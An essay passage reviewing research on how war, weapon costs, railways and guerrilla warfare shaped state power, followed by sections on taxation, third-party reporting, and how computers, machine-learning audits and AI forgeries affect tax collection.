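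Mangini and Petroff test the idea with a map of 6,378 fortified places, mostly in central Europe. New walls built after 1450 stood closer to state borders than older walls did. More old borders also disappeared in districts that received artillery-proof walls than in other districts, but only after 1600, around the time of the Thirty Years' War. The map dates the artillery-proof walls only to between 1450 and 1800, so it can't show that they were built before the borders disappeared. States may have fortified land they were already fighting over.

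If the argument is right, it partly reconciles Abramson with the bellicists. Cities rich enough to build and man their own walls could stay independent, while others had to join a state or fall to one. A large state that couldn't move money to its borders was also vulnerable, because an invader who broke through found the interior undefended.

Growing trade might have favored small states at first and large ones later, without any change in weapons. *Political Geography and Pre-Industrial Development* (Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2019) models rulers whose control weakens with distance from their capital. As secure property and fair courts become more valuable to the economy, towns at the edges of kingdoms break away, because a small state can offer both good law and firm control. Once the gains from good law can pay for the officials and soldiers to extend it over a wide area, larger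 states absorb these towns. Yearly data on European territories from 1000 to 1850 broadly match this rise and fall of small states. States in the model still come into conflict over land, but the pressure for change comes from the economy.

The historian Martoccio goes further and doubts that "state" is the right unit for most of Europe before the late seventeenth century, when private contractors still ran much of its warfare. Florence ruled hundreds of small communities outright and had partial authority over several formerly independent cities. It also belonged to leagues with other cities and remained legally subject to the Holy Roman Emperor. Abramson's study and the one by Cederman and colleagues both rely on mapped borders, which don't show these arrangements. Their findings are therefore most reliable for the great powers and for the later part of the period.

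### Wars that built weaker states

China's history suggests that war alone did not make states strong. Dincecco and Wang (2017), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run*, count 1,468 major land conflicts in China between 1000 and 1799, against 856 in Europe. Yet in the 1780s, government revenue per head was worth about 15 grams of gold in the Dutch Republic, 11 in England and less than half a gram in China.

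Most European conflicts were between states, whereas more than 65 percent of China's were rebellions and civil wars. On average, Europe had nearly 85 sovereign states at a time and China had 1.5. European merchants and nobles who disliked a tax could bargain with their ruler, because they could threaten to move to a neighboring state and a ruler with enemies on several sides needed their loyalty. Few Chinese landowners could make that threat. Emperors may also have kept taxes low because they couldn't supervise distant collectors, whose abuses might set off a revolt. War strengthened the Chinese government in other ways. For example, the Ming dynasty built more than 500 garrisons, many of them in areas prone to rebellion.

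China may be the case where war selected a large state most completely. Several scholars link its first unification, in 221 BCE, to the preceding centuries of fighting among rival kingdoms. Once one kingdom had won, its rulers faced much less of the competition that kept European rulers raising revenue. But Dincecco and Wang compare only two regions, so they can't separate the effect of political unity from the other differences between China and Europe.

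In much of sub-Saharan Africa, land was plentiful and people were scarce, so the usual aim of war was to seize captives rather than territory. Frequent small raids gave rulers less reason to build an administration over a fixed area. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argues that Latin American elites after independence were too divided to use foreign threats as an occasion for reform. But Cameron Thies finds that lasting rivalries between Latin American states strengthened them in the twentieth century, even if individual wars did not.

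Political institutions mattered as well. *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2025) points out that in medieval Europe parliaments controlled war taxes while monarchs controlled the spending. Parliaments were reluctant to pay for wars they couldn't supervise, and the deadlock became more dangerous as war became more expensive. In 101 territories of western Europe between 1500 and 1800, a decade of continuous war with other states raised the yearly chance of a reform that weakened parliament's control of taxes by 3.6 percentage points. By 1789, the crown had gained control of both taxing and spending in more than half the territories, and parliament had gained control of both in 10 percent. The Ottoman sultan already controlled both, so his expensive wars enlarged the empire without forcing the same reform.

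Even in Europe, absolutist monarchies were often less centralized than the name suggests. All but one of those in the sample gave regional assemblies or towns control of some spending in return for war funds. War could thus expand a ruler's power to tax while leaving much of the money under local control.

War's effect on the state may depend mostly on where the money comes from. *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run* compares wars around the world since 1816 that governments financed with taxes with those they financed with foreign loans. A government that taxes for war has to learn what its people own and check that they pay, and it may have to share power with them to win their consent. As in Tilly's loop, these institutions outlast the war. A government that borrows abroad can put this work off until it has to repay the loan from taxes. But if it defaults, and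 its creditors cancel the debt or accept something other than tax revenue, the war leaves no lasting fiscal capacity. Queralt concludes that the growth of global lending in the nineteenth century weakened the link between war and state-building.

### How far the pattern extends

European concentration kept rising after 1790. In the historical atlas Cederman and colleagues use for the later period, it jumped during the Napoleonic wars and stayed above 0.3 for the rest of the nineteenth century. Boix's count of about 25 states in 1830 suggests that most of Europe's small states disappeared in these few decades, although his counting rules differ from Abramson's.

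The trend reversed after the First World War broke up the multiethnic empires. Concentration fell, and after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia collapsed, it reached 0.17, a level last seen in the early seventeenth century. War was still expensive, but Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism broke up large states and that new norms against conquest protected small ones. Expensive weapons therefore don't lead to larger states if conquered people refuse to be ruled or other governments refuse to accept the conquest.

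The bellicist theory survives in a narrower form than Tilly's slogan that war made the state. In early modern Europe, war between states helped a few powers take a growing share of the land, while many small states survived beside them. If AI makes military power more expensive, that history is a reason to expect a wider gap between the largest powers and the rest, but only a weak reason to expect small states to disappear. It is an even weaker reason to expect stronger tax systems or parliaments, unless governments have to raise the money from their own people.

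## When weapons became cheap, did power disperse?

If costly war helped a few states take most of Europe's land, cheap weapons should have helped ordinary people take back some power. The English writer George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that an age tends toward despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that when the weapon is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance." He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

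Two months after Hiroshima, Orwell asked how hard the atomic bomb would be to manufacture. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended national sovereignty and the centralized police state, or plunged the world back into barbarism. Since only three or four countries could build one, he expected two or three giant states to divide the world between them. He feared that subject peoples would lose all power to revolt.

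### Orwell's own cases

Orwell thought the flintlock musket had made the American and French revolutions possible, and that the breech-loading rifle had then allowed Boers, Bulgarians, Ethiopians, Moroccans and even Tibetans to fight for their independence. But he thought a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it." In most of his cases, either the stronger side had an answer or the weaker side had more than rifles.

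The Boers had excellent rifles, but Britain sent more than 400,000 soldiers to South Africa, burned farms, moved civilians into camps and won in 1902. Moroccan fighters in the Rif mountains destroyed a Spanish army in 1921, but France and Spain together defeated them five years later. The Bulgarian rising of 1876 failed, and Bulgaria gained autonomy only after Russia beat the Ottomans in 1878. Tibetans drove out a Chinese garrison in 1912, after the dynasty that sent it had collapsed. Ethiopia's victory over Italy at Adwa in 1896 fits the rule best, but the winning army of perhaps 100,000 men served Emperor Menelik II, who had imported many of the rifles and was using them to enlarge and centralize his empire.

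The American and French revolutions pose a different problem for Orwell's rule. He treated popular power and a weak state as if they came together, but often they don't. Muskets may have helped both peoples overthrow a ruler, though the Americans also relied on French money, troops and warships, and both peoples ended up with a stronger central government. When armed farmers in Massachusetts rose against taxes and debt collection in 1786, the alarm helped persuade the states to give a new federal government the power to tax. France's revolutionaries created the country's first uniform tax system.

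### Who fights and who rules

In the *Politics*, Aristotle observed that early Greek cities relied on cavalry and were oligarchies, and that more citizens gained a share in government as heavy infantry grew stronger.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. He expected a high ratio to reduce inequality, because people can ask for something in return when rulers need them as soldiers. He thought inequality also depended on how easily an army could suppress everyone else. According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he thought power would disperse where defense was stronger than attack and concentrate where attack was stronger. He expected political units to grow larger and more concentrated.

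The historian Carroll Quigley considered skill as well as price. He argued that weapons amateurs can afford and use favor majority rule, while weapons that need specialists favor minority rule. Orwell counted the longbow as democratic, and it was cheap, but an archer needed years of practice.

The chronology is a problem for this line of reasoning, which suggests a bleak future for democracy if governments can fight with automated weapons and no longer need many willing soldiers. Longbowmen, pikemen and gunners had ended the dominance of the mounted knight by about 1500, but most Europeans did not get the vote for another three or four centuries. Soldiers' political weight may also have depended less on their numbers than on how hard they were to replace. The heavy infantrymen of Athens were prosperous enough to buy their own armor and to organize, and the city's fleet needed skilled rowers,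 many of them poor. Both groups were much harder to replace than untrained peasants carrying muskets.

### Cheap guns and strong kings

Early modern Europe offers a long test of Orwell's rule, because the cost of making guns fell there for centuries. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, pieced together weapon prices from England, France and Germany. He compares them with the cost of the labor and materials that went into the weapons. He also compares them with the prices of civilian goods that needed similar materials and skills, spades in England and nails in France. If p is the price of a weapon and q the price of a spade, he estimates

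ln(p/q) = c − d·t + (adjustments for input costs)

where c is a constant, t is the year, and d is how much faster productivity grew in making weapons than in making spades. For English pistols, d is 1.1 percent a year. With input costs unchanged, the price of a pistol in spades would have fallen by about four-fifths between 1556 and 1706.

| Weapon | Years | Yearly productivity growth, from input costs | Yearly productivity growth, from spades or nails |
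|---|---|---|---|
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Productivity in most of the pre-industrial economy grew by 0.1 percent a year or less. Hoffman's estimates rest on few prices, only seven for English muskets, and the French musket figures could be due to chance. But they leave out most improvements in quality, which were large. In the French army around 1600, a soldier could fire a matchlock about once a minute, half the shots misfired, and only about 40 percent of the infantry had guns. That comes to 0.2 successful shots a minute per infantryman (1 × 0.5 × 0.4). By 1750 all the infantrymen had flintlocks, which they could fire three times a minute with a third of the shots misfiring, so the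 figure was 2.

Muskets were also simple to make, as Orwell's rule requires. English village blacksmiths easily made matchlocks, and the monopoly Charles I granted the gun makers in 1631 was ineffective at first. Yet central governments in England and much of Europe grew stronger over the same centuries.

One reason is that guns were only part of the cost of an army. Soldiers also needed food and pay, often for years. If a musket makes up a twentieth of a soldier's yearly cost, halving its price makes the army only 2.5 percent cheaper. A rebel leader who can now afford the muskets still has to raise money for the other 95 percent of the original cost.

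Drill also gave standing armies an advantage. Firing a matchlock took some 32 steps, so musketeers were nearly helpless between shots. In volley fire, the front rank fired and then reloaded while the ranks behind took its place, so fire was nearly continuous. This worked only if the men had practiced together. The method spread quickly among governments, as Hoffman recounts in *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest of the Globe?* (2006). The Dutch devised it in 1594 and began using it in 1599. A description was in print by 1603, and Dutch instructors and foreign veterans of the Dutch army carried it to other states.

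Hoffman attributes the steady improvement to a tournament among rulers. The winner gained glory and revenue from conquered land, while the rulers of major states risked little personally if they lost. After each round, the others copied the winner's weapons and methods. Gunpowder weapons worked best when a ruler concentrated his spending on key ports, a few border fortresses and large, consolidated armies, so the contest rewarded central control of taxes and supply. Guns could become cheaper while money sensitivity stayed the same or rose.

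Other regions had guns without this combination. Indian rulers in the eighteenth century fought one another, but raising taxes and centralizing them was too difficult politically. Japanese armies discovered volley fire some twenty years before the Dutch, but the Tokugawa shoguns then defeated all their rivals, which ended the military competition. China's main enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of little use. Relative to food, muskets cost three to nine times as much in China as in England and France, although the Chinese figures are one official's estimates. If those estimates are roughly right, expensive guns did not help China's rulers collect more from their subjects.

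### Railways and armies of millions

Cheap muskets did not put a larger share of the population under arms. Great powers at war had an average of 1.8 percent of their people in their armed forces in the seventeenth century, 1.6 percent in the eighteenth and 1.7 percent in the nineteenth. The share doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth century. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, attribute the rise of mass armies to railways and their decline to precision weapons.

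Before railways, food limited the size of armies. Wagons could not carry enough to feed hundreds of thousands of men and their horses, so armies lived off the land they crossed. Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would otherwise have starved. Trains could bring men, food and ammunition to the front continuously, and the telegraph let generals command the troops.

An earlier version of the paper, a 2012 working paper by Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, describes the test in detail. The test covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, with 443 observations, each for one country in one year of war. The researchers compare each country with itself before and after three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war; and 1970, around the time modern cruise missiles appeared.

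| Change after | Size of forces | Share of population serving |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | −24,000 (could be chance) | +0.3 points (could be chance) |
| 1859 | +2.03 million | +2.1 points |
| 1970 | −1.17 million | −2.0 points |

Much else changed around 1859, so Onorato and colleagues also measure the length of each country's railways. Each extra thousand kilometers of track is associated with about 44,000 more troops, or 32,000 to 35,000 after they control for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. When they control for track length and cruise missiles, the increase in army size after 1859 shrinks to about 220,000 troops and could be due to chance. The increase in the share of the population serving falls only to 1.2 percentage points and remains statistically significant, so railway length does not explain all of it.

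Governments that expected war generally took over existing railways or influenced their routes, but did not build more track overall. So the link between railways and army size probably doesn't exist just because states that wanted big armies built more railways. Between 1813 and 1917, Britain's navy grew by a little over 150 percent and its army by more than 1,200 percent, as we would expect if trains mainly helped armies. However, Britain's long land war in France would have required a larger army in any case.

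The evidence on precision weapons is weaker. In wartime, countries with cruise missiles had a smaller share of their people under arms, by 1.3 percentage points in the simplest version of the test. The link disappears when the researchers leave out the two world wars. Great powers have also fought few wars since 1970 and may not have needed mass armies for them.

The small effect of the French Revolution is more surprising, because its leaders proclaimed the "nation in arms" and ordered a mass call-up in 1793. France had about 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice as many as at its 1747 peak. But the population had also grown, so the share serving rose by only about 60 percent, to 2.7 percent, and it fell to 1.7 percent in 1795. The French army of 1918 was 6.6 times the size of Napoleon's in 1812.

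Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, nevertheless argue that the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars changed the nature of warfare. Both findings can be right, since patriotic soldiers may desert less and fight differently even if armies are not much larger. The test for 1789 also averages Napoleon's campaigns with the wars of quieter decades, which could hide a temporary jump in army size. Onorato and colleagues use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism and find that higher literacy is associated with larger armies only where railways were extensive, perhaps because governments without railways could not feed all the men whom nationalism had made willing to serve.

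The railway fits Orwell's argument poorly. It was expensive and needed heavy industry, yet it brought ordinary men into armies on a scale that the cheap musket never had. Governments also needed a fairer way to recruit these men. Universal conscription, which neither exempted property owners nor let the rich buy substitutes, was more common where railways were longer. Russia adopted it in 1874, France permanently in 1905 and Britain in 1916. Several countries introduced universal suffrage around the First World War, much as Andreski's theory would suggest, but their central governments kept control of the weapons.

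Democracy spread while mass armies shrank. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and the number of democracies in the world rose steeply over the next quarter century. This is evidence that democracy does not depend immediately on mass armies, although voting rights could last for some time after the military need that helped create them has faded.

### Rifles against occupiers

Guerrilla war is the best evidence for Orwell's rule, but it also contradicted his forecast about the bomb. Insurgents forced France out of Vietnam and Algeria, and later outlasted two nuclear powers, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Many of them carried Kalashnikovs, cheap automatic rifles that the Soviet army adopted in 1949 and that factories in many countries later made by the tens of millions. Orwell's rule could support opposite predictions because expensive nuclear weapons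 were dominant in one kind of war and cheap rifles in another.

Cheap rifles work well against an occupier because it has to protect everything it wants to use, while guerrillas choose where to attack. A government that posts ten men at each of a thousand bridges and offices needs 10,000 soldiers, yet a band of fifty outnumbers any single post five to one. Rudyard Kipling's poem *Arithmetic on the Frontier* (1886) compares the cost of a British officer's education, two thousand pounds, with the "ten-rupee jezail", a cheap Afghan musket, that kills him. Guns kept Britain out of the hills along the Afghan frontier, where it left most tribes to run their own affairs, but did not threaten its close control of the plains of northwestern India.

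An occupier usually also needs people to work, pay taxes and obey officials, so a hostile population can make a military victory worthless. Refusing to cooperate is a weaker defense against a government that wants only a mine or an oil field and can run it with few local workers. Even then, the government has to guard the roads and pipelines, unless it is willing to kill or expel the people living nearby.

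Rifles alone rarely decided who governed. The Chinese Communists began as guerrillas, but won the civil war in 1949 with large field armies and artillery. Vietnamese forces beat France at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 with heavy guns, many from China, and North Vietnamese tanks entered Saigon in 1975, two years after American combat troops had left. In Algeria, the French army had largely contained the rebels inside the country by 1960, but staying became politically unsustainable for France. Afghan fighters received American anti-aircraft missiles and could retreat into Pakistan. All these insurgents had foreign support or an enemy that could go home, while rebels fighting their own country's government often have neither.

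Rebels who won usually concentrated power again. The Chinese and Vietnamese Communists and Algeria's National Liberation Front all built one-party states. To survive their wars, they had already had to raise money, punish deserters and suppress rival movements, much as Tilly's lords did. They also had reason to disarm anyone who might use the same methods against them. Selection explains part of the pattern, since loosely organized rebels are less likely to win.

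Power dispersed where no faction could suppress the others. Somalia's government fell in 1991 and Afghanistan's in 1992, and rival militias then fought over both capitals. Cheap rifles had made central rule very hard to restore, but most civilians had no more say over the militias than they'd had over the old governments.

The price of a weapon affects who can join a fight, but lasting control also depends on organization. Europe's kings had the revenue to pay drilled troops, the industrial powers could feed and direct millions of men, and the insurgents who went on to govern had disciplined parties. Unlike a musket, AI might provide some of that organization by planning operations, training recruits and managing supplies. A small group with cheap AI could then have more of the organization that rebels have usually lacked, although its government could use the same tools.

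## Why could modern states tax so much?

Kings and insurgents both needed a steady income, and armed men alone don't provide one. A collector has to find out what people have produced, then take a share before they hide it, eat it or let it spoil. Finding out what people have produced was once very hard. It depends on legibility, meaning how easily a ruler can see who owns, earns or does what. In the early twentieth century, most governments in what are now rich countries still collected less than a tenth of national income. By the end of that century, they collected between a third and a half.

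### Grain and cassava

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue in *The Origin of the State* that the first states depended on crops that could easily be taken from farmers. The usual account, which goes back to Adam Smith, instead credits productive farming, which gave farmers a surplus that fed kings, soldiers and scribes. Grain ripens all at once, so farmers must store it for the year, and a collector who arrives after the harvest finds it in one place, dry and easy to carry. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat it. Once dug up it soon rots, and roots and tubers are about 70 percent water, so hauling them to a distant capital makes little sense.

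On this view, taxation can create a surplus. Suppose a family needs ten sacks of grain a year. Without a tax, the population grows until the land is so crowded that each family harvests exactly ten. If a lord then takes two sacks from every family, the population shrinks, leaving more land for each remaining family. The population stabilizes when each family harvests twelve sacks and keeps ten. Each family now produces a surplus of two sacks, which did not exist before the tax.

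To test the idea, Mayshar and colleagues use an atlas of pre-industrial societies that ranks each on a five-step scale, from no authority above the village to a large state. States may have pushed farmers into growing grain, so simply comparing grain and root societies could mislead. The researchers therefore predict each society's main crop from how many more calories per hectare the local climate allows from cereals than from roots. They find that growing cereals moves a society up by about one step, for example from a tribe to a small chiefdom. Once they account for this, more fertile land has no clear effect on a society's rank.

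Mayshar and colleagues also use the exchange of crops that followed Columbus as evidence. Before 1500 the Americas had cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes, but maize was their only major cereal. The Old World had the other major cereals but, of the main root crops, only yams. The exchange changed grain's advantage over roots almost everywhere, and across 151 present-day countries, hierarchy increased more where that advantage grew more. But they find most of the effect in the sixteenth century, while they say Europe and Africa adopted the new crops mainly in the seventeenth. Colonial conquest in the meantime could explain part of the effect. Excluding colonies and protectorates shrinks the estimate by about a third.

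The results from the atlas are sensitive to the choice of method. *The Origin of the State* (Cook, Duprey and colleagues, 2023), a replication of the study, reproduced its main table and then varied the method. When the most extreme 3 percent of values for grain's advantage were capped, the effect of cereals was no longer statistically significant. With controls for climate type, some versions favored fertile land over grain as the explanation. The replication did not re-examine the evidence from the Columbian exchange or from ancient cities, which also favors grain. In the Old World, 21 percent of map squares with wild relatives of cereals but not of roots had a city by AD 400, compared with 1.3 percent of the other squares. So early states seem to have developed mostly where people grew grain, though it is less certain that fertility made no difference.

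### Coltan and gold

Eastern Congo allows a closer look at how taxation begins, because armed groups there have set up taxes within living memory. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) examines when an armed group settles down as a stationary bandit. Surveyors visited 239 villages and asked about the history of the villages and their 411 mines back to 1995.

Coltan and gold are the region's main minerals. A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry the ore out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, which anyone at a roadblock can see. A gold miner finds between 0.1 and 10 grams a day and can hide it by swallowing it. Both minerals had price booms that had little to do with events in Congo. In 2000, Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used coltan, and speculation drove the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The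 price of gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for safety.

The table gives the change in the yearly chance of each outcome, in percentage points, when the world price rises about 2.7-fold (one unit on the study's logarithmic scale).

| Outcome | Coltan price rises | Gold price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Armed group taxes ore leaving the mine | +6 | −4 (could be chance) |
| Armed group charges a fee to work at the mine | +1 (could be chance) | +4 (weak evidence) |
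| Armed group controls the mine | +7 | +5 (could be chance) |
| Armed group controls the village | +4 (could be chance) | +12 |
| Armed group taxes the village food market | −3 | +7 |
| Armed group runs a tax administration in the village | −5 | +7 |

Armed groups settled at the mines and taxed the sacks when coltan became valuable, but when gold became valuable they settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money, typically hours away on foot. Taxing a village takes more administration than manning a roadblock, because the group has to know who lives there and what they sell. When coltan let groups live off a roadblock, they dismantled their village tax offices, much as a state funded mainly by a resource (a rentier state) has little reason to learn what its people earn.

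The contrast at the mines is less sharp than the summary suggests, because the estimate for control of gold mines is nearly as large as the one for coltan, though less precise. The two booms also drew different groups, with militias and foreign-backed groups responding to coltan and Congolese soldiers running private rackets accounting for much of the response to gold. This difference doesn't explain the change in village administration, because that change is larger when Sánchez de la Sierra compares each organization only with itself. The data rely on villagers' memories, sometimes of events more than fifteen years earlier.

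The NDC-R shows how extensively an armed group can tax. In 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It took a census in each village, collected a monthly poll tax, issued mining permits and charged businesses a 10 percent turnover tax, a rate it chose to compete with the official government's. But it had one member for every sixteen taxpayers, a heavy burden on people that poor. Stopping such taxes does not necessarily help the people who pay them. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, reports that when a military operation made it impossible for rebels to tax villagers, the rebels began to plunder them.

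European governments faced a similar choice. England's valuable overseas trade passed through a few ports, where customs officers could tax it cheaply. France depended more on internal trade and needed tolls, poll taxes and a larger organization to collect them.

### Payrolls and witnesses

Like gold, and unlike bulky coltan, most income in a modern economy is hard for tax collectors to see. Modern states can tax salaries and bank interest because of third-party reporting, in which someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or bank, tells the government about the income. Many governments also make employers deduct the tax before paying wages.

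Third-party reporting greatly reduces tax evasion. A 2012 study by the US Internal Revenue Service put evasion at 56 percent of income where there was little or no reporting by others, and under 5 percent where there was a lot. Denmark ran an experiment with a random sample of 42,784 taxpayers in 2007 and 2008. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that people evaded tax on only 0.2 to 0.9 percent of income that a third party also reported, depending on the type of income. Danes are known for their willingness to pay taxes, but they evaded far more on income that only they reported.

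An employer and its workers could still agree to report low wages and split the savings. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, explain why large firms rarely manage this. A large firm needs accurate records to function, and many employees see them. Any one of them might give the firm away, out of anger, conscience or carelessness. If each of N employees does so with probability ε, the chance that the government finds out is

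q = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

A firm that evades tax is caught with probability q, and it then pays the evaded tax plus a fine equal to a fraction θ of that tax. Each dollar of evaded tax therefore costs the firm q(1 + θ) dollars on average, so evasion is profitable only if q(1 + θ) is less than one.

If each employee has a 1 percent chance of exposing tax evasion, and a firm that is caught pays the evaded tax plus a fine of half that amount, evading a dollar of tax costs a firm of five about 7 cents on average. It costs a firm of 50 about 59 cents, and a firm of 110 slightly more than the dollar saved. The government can therefore deter large firms from evading without heavy fines or many audits. This solves an old puzzle in economics, since standard models of crime predict far more tax evasion than rich countries have.

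In the model, everyone in the firm knows the true figures. If employees instead know only their own pay, the firm can still hide the income of a few top earners, although their share of the total becomes negligible as the firm grows. Kleven and colleagues point out that corporate tax shelters work this way, hiding large sums that only a few accountants know about.

If they are right, taxes should have grown as people moved from farms and workshops into paid jobs. Jensen (2022), in *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System*, traces this shift using data from 100 countries, as well as data from the United States since 1870 and Mexico since 1960. In poor countries, most people are employees only near the top of the income distribution, and the income tax exempts nearly everyone below them. As more people with lower incomes become employees, governments lower the exemption threshold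 to tax them.

Economic growth could drive both the shift to employee jobs and the expansion of income taxes, so Jensen also studies an American development program of the 1950s and 1960s that moved people into employee jobs. Lawsuits led to differences in the program's timing that had little to do with tax policy. The share of employees, the income tax base and state income tax revenue all rose.

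### Technology, war and the vote

In *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (2009), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that Western governments could not have grown from about 5 percent of output in the late nineteenth century to 40 or 50 percent today without modern communications, transport and record-keeping. A central office needs these to supervise distant staff, keep files on millions of people and send them pensions. People may have wanted a larger government long before these technologies made it possible.

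The 5 percent figure is too low for some earlier states. Britain already collected more than 10 percent of national income in taxes in the 1780s, half a century before the electric telegraph. Much of that came from customs and from excises on goods such as beer, which a few officials could inspect at ports and breweries. In 1803 the government halved its income tax rate to 5 percent but required those who paid out rent, interest and salaries to deduct the tax first. This third-party collection was done with pen and paper, and the tax raised nearly as much as before.

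War prompted the British income tax, which Parliament repealed in 1816, the year after Waterloo. War also brought the income tax to ordinary Americans. About 4 million people paid it in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945, after Congress had made employers withhold it from wages. These cases seem to support Tilly strongly, but Kleven and colleagues find the same long-run curve in all 14 advanced countries they examine. Taxes stay low for decades, climb during the twentieth century and then level off, and all the growth comes from taxes that rely on information from third parties. Taxes climbed mostly around the world wars in Britain but smoothly in neutral Sweden.

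Sweden built a large tax state without fighting, but that doesn't show that war was irrelevant, because neutral countries also armed themselves and could copy methods that countries at war had devised. A stronger objection to the bellicist theory is that Europe had fought expensive wars for centuries, and none left behind taxes on the scale that followed the two world wars. The obvious difference is that by 1914 a large part of the population worked for employers who kept payrolls.

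The vote is the other main candidate explanation, since poorer voters have more reason to want pensions and schools that richer people pay for. The simplest version of this doesn't fit France, which adopted a general income tax only in 1914, although men had had the vote since 1848. But voters surely affected how much governments chose to collect once they were able to. Kleven and colleagues can't measure that influence with their model, because it assumes that people always want to spend the same share of their income on public services, so any growth in government has to come from better enforcement. Rich countries now have much the same technology but collect anywhere from around 35 percent to around 50, so what a government is able to collect is better understood as an upper limit, and politics determines how close a country gets to it.

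### What computers have changed so far

Taxes as a share of output leveled off in the late twentieth century, just as tax offices were getting computers. By then, rich countries had little left to save on collection. The Internal Revenue Service spent about 34 cents to collect each $100 in 2023, although this leaves out the time and money that employers and taxpayers spend on compliance. Cheaper clerical work will barely change that figure. Governments have more to gain from collecting unpaid tax, which the agency estimates at around 15 percent of what Americans owe. Much of it is owed on business income that no third party reports to the agency.

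Poor countries have more to gain. Dzansi, Jensen, Lagakos and Telli ran a randomized trial in Ghana, where many houses have no usable address, and reported it in *Technology and Tax Capacity* (2022). In one municipality, some property tax collectors received tablets with maps that guided them to each building, and others did not. The collectors with tablets delivered 27 percent more bills and brought in 103 percent more money. Revenue per bill was therefore about 60 percent higher, so finding the houses was only part of the gain. These collectors also learned sooner which households were able and willing to pay, and spent their time there, though they still had to visit in person.

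Software can also replace contact with officials who take bribes. Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, studied a trial of electronic tax filing in Tajikistan. Average tax payments hardly changed. But firms that had probably been evading tax paid about twice as much as before, and firms that had probably been honest paid less, apparently because officials had been overcharging them.

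More data does not always mean more revenue, because firms can cheat elsewhere in their accounts. *Dodging the Taxman*, by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, describes how Ecuador's tax agency wrote to firms whose declared sales fell short of what other records showed. The firms raised their declared sales as asked, but for every extra dollar of sales they also declared 96 cents of extra costs, which the agency couldn't check as easily.

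### Algorithms as auditors

Machine learning might help tax authorities choose whom to audit. Battaglini and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, trained a model on past Italian audits. They estimate that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with ones the model chose would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 percent. Because the estimate is based on past records, it doesn't account for how evaders might adapt.

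*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Senegal in which inspectors chose half of the country's yearly audits and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. Inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the formula chose, and those audits uncovered 89 percent less evasion than the ones inspectors chose. The formula was simple, but Bachas and colleagues calculate that machine learning would have improved the results only moderately. Inspectors knew things about local businesses that were not in the files. Senegal also lacks the decades of detailed returns that algorithms can learn from in Italy, which suggests that algorithms will help most where the state is already good at collecting information.

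Image recognition gets around this by creating new records. In 2022 the French tax authority searched aerial photographs of nine *départements* for undeclared swimming pools, which raise a house's taxable value. It found more than 20,000, worth about €10 million in tax. An earlier version of the software had been wrong about 30 percent of the time, sometimes mistaking solar panels for pools, but officials could correct such errors by looking at the picture.

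Errors about people are harder to correct. The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded full repayment, often over minor paperwork mistakes, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Much of the harm came from harsh rules and from officials who ignored complaints, but the software let the authority apply those rules to many families at once with little effort.

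Tax evaders can use AI too. AppZen, a company that checks expense claims for employers, reported that AI-made receipts were about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents it caught in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. Those forgeries were aimed at employers, but the same tools can produce an invoice for a cost that a self-employed builder never had. Such an invoice is much less useful where the supposed seller also has to report the sale. In a trial in Chile that Kleven and colleagues cite, threatening firms with an audit had far less effect on sales that both buyer and seller reported, presumably because there was less cheating to correct. Italy has required most businesses to send their invoices through a government system since 2019, so a forged invoice there has no matching record.

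AI may also reduce the number of employees who could reveal tax evasion. In the model of the firm with 110 employees, evasion cost slightly more on average than it saved. If software takes over most of the work and the firm keeps 20 people, evading a dollar of tax costs it only 27 cents on average, assuming the same fine and the same chance that any one employee talks. Banks, customers and suppliers would still hold records of the firm's dealings, and the state would have to rely on them more heavily. It would also lose the tax on the wages the firm no longer paid.

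## Did the internet weaken states as predicted, and what is predicted of AI?

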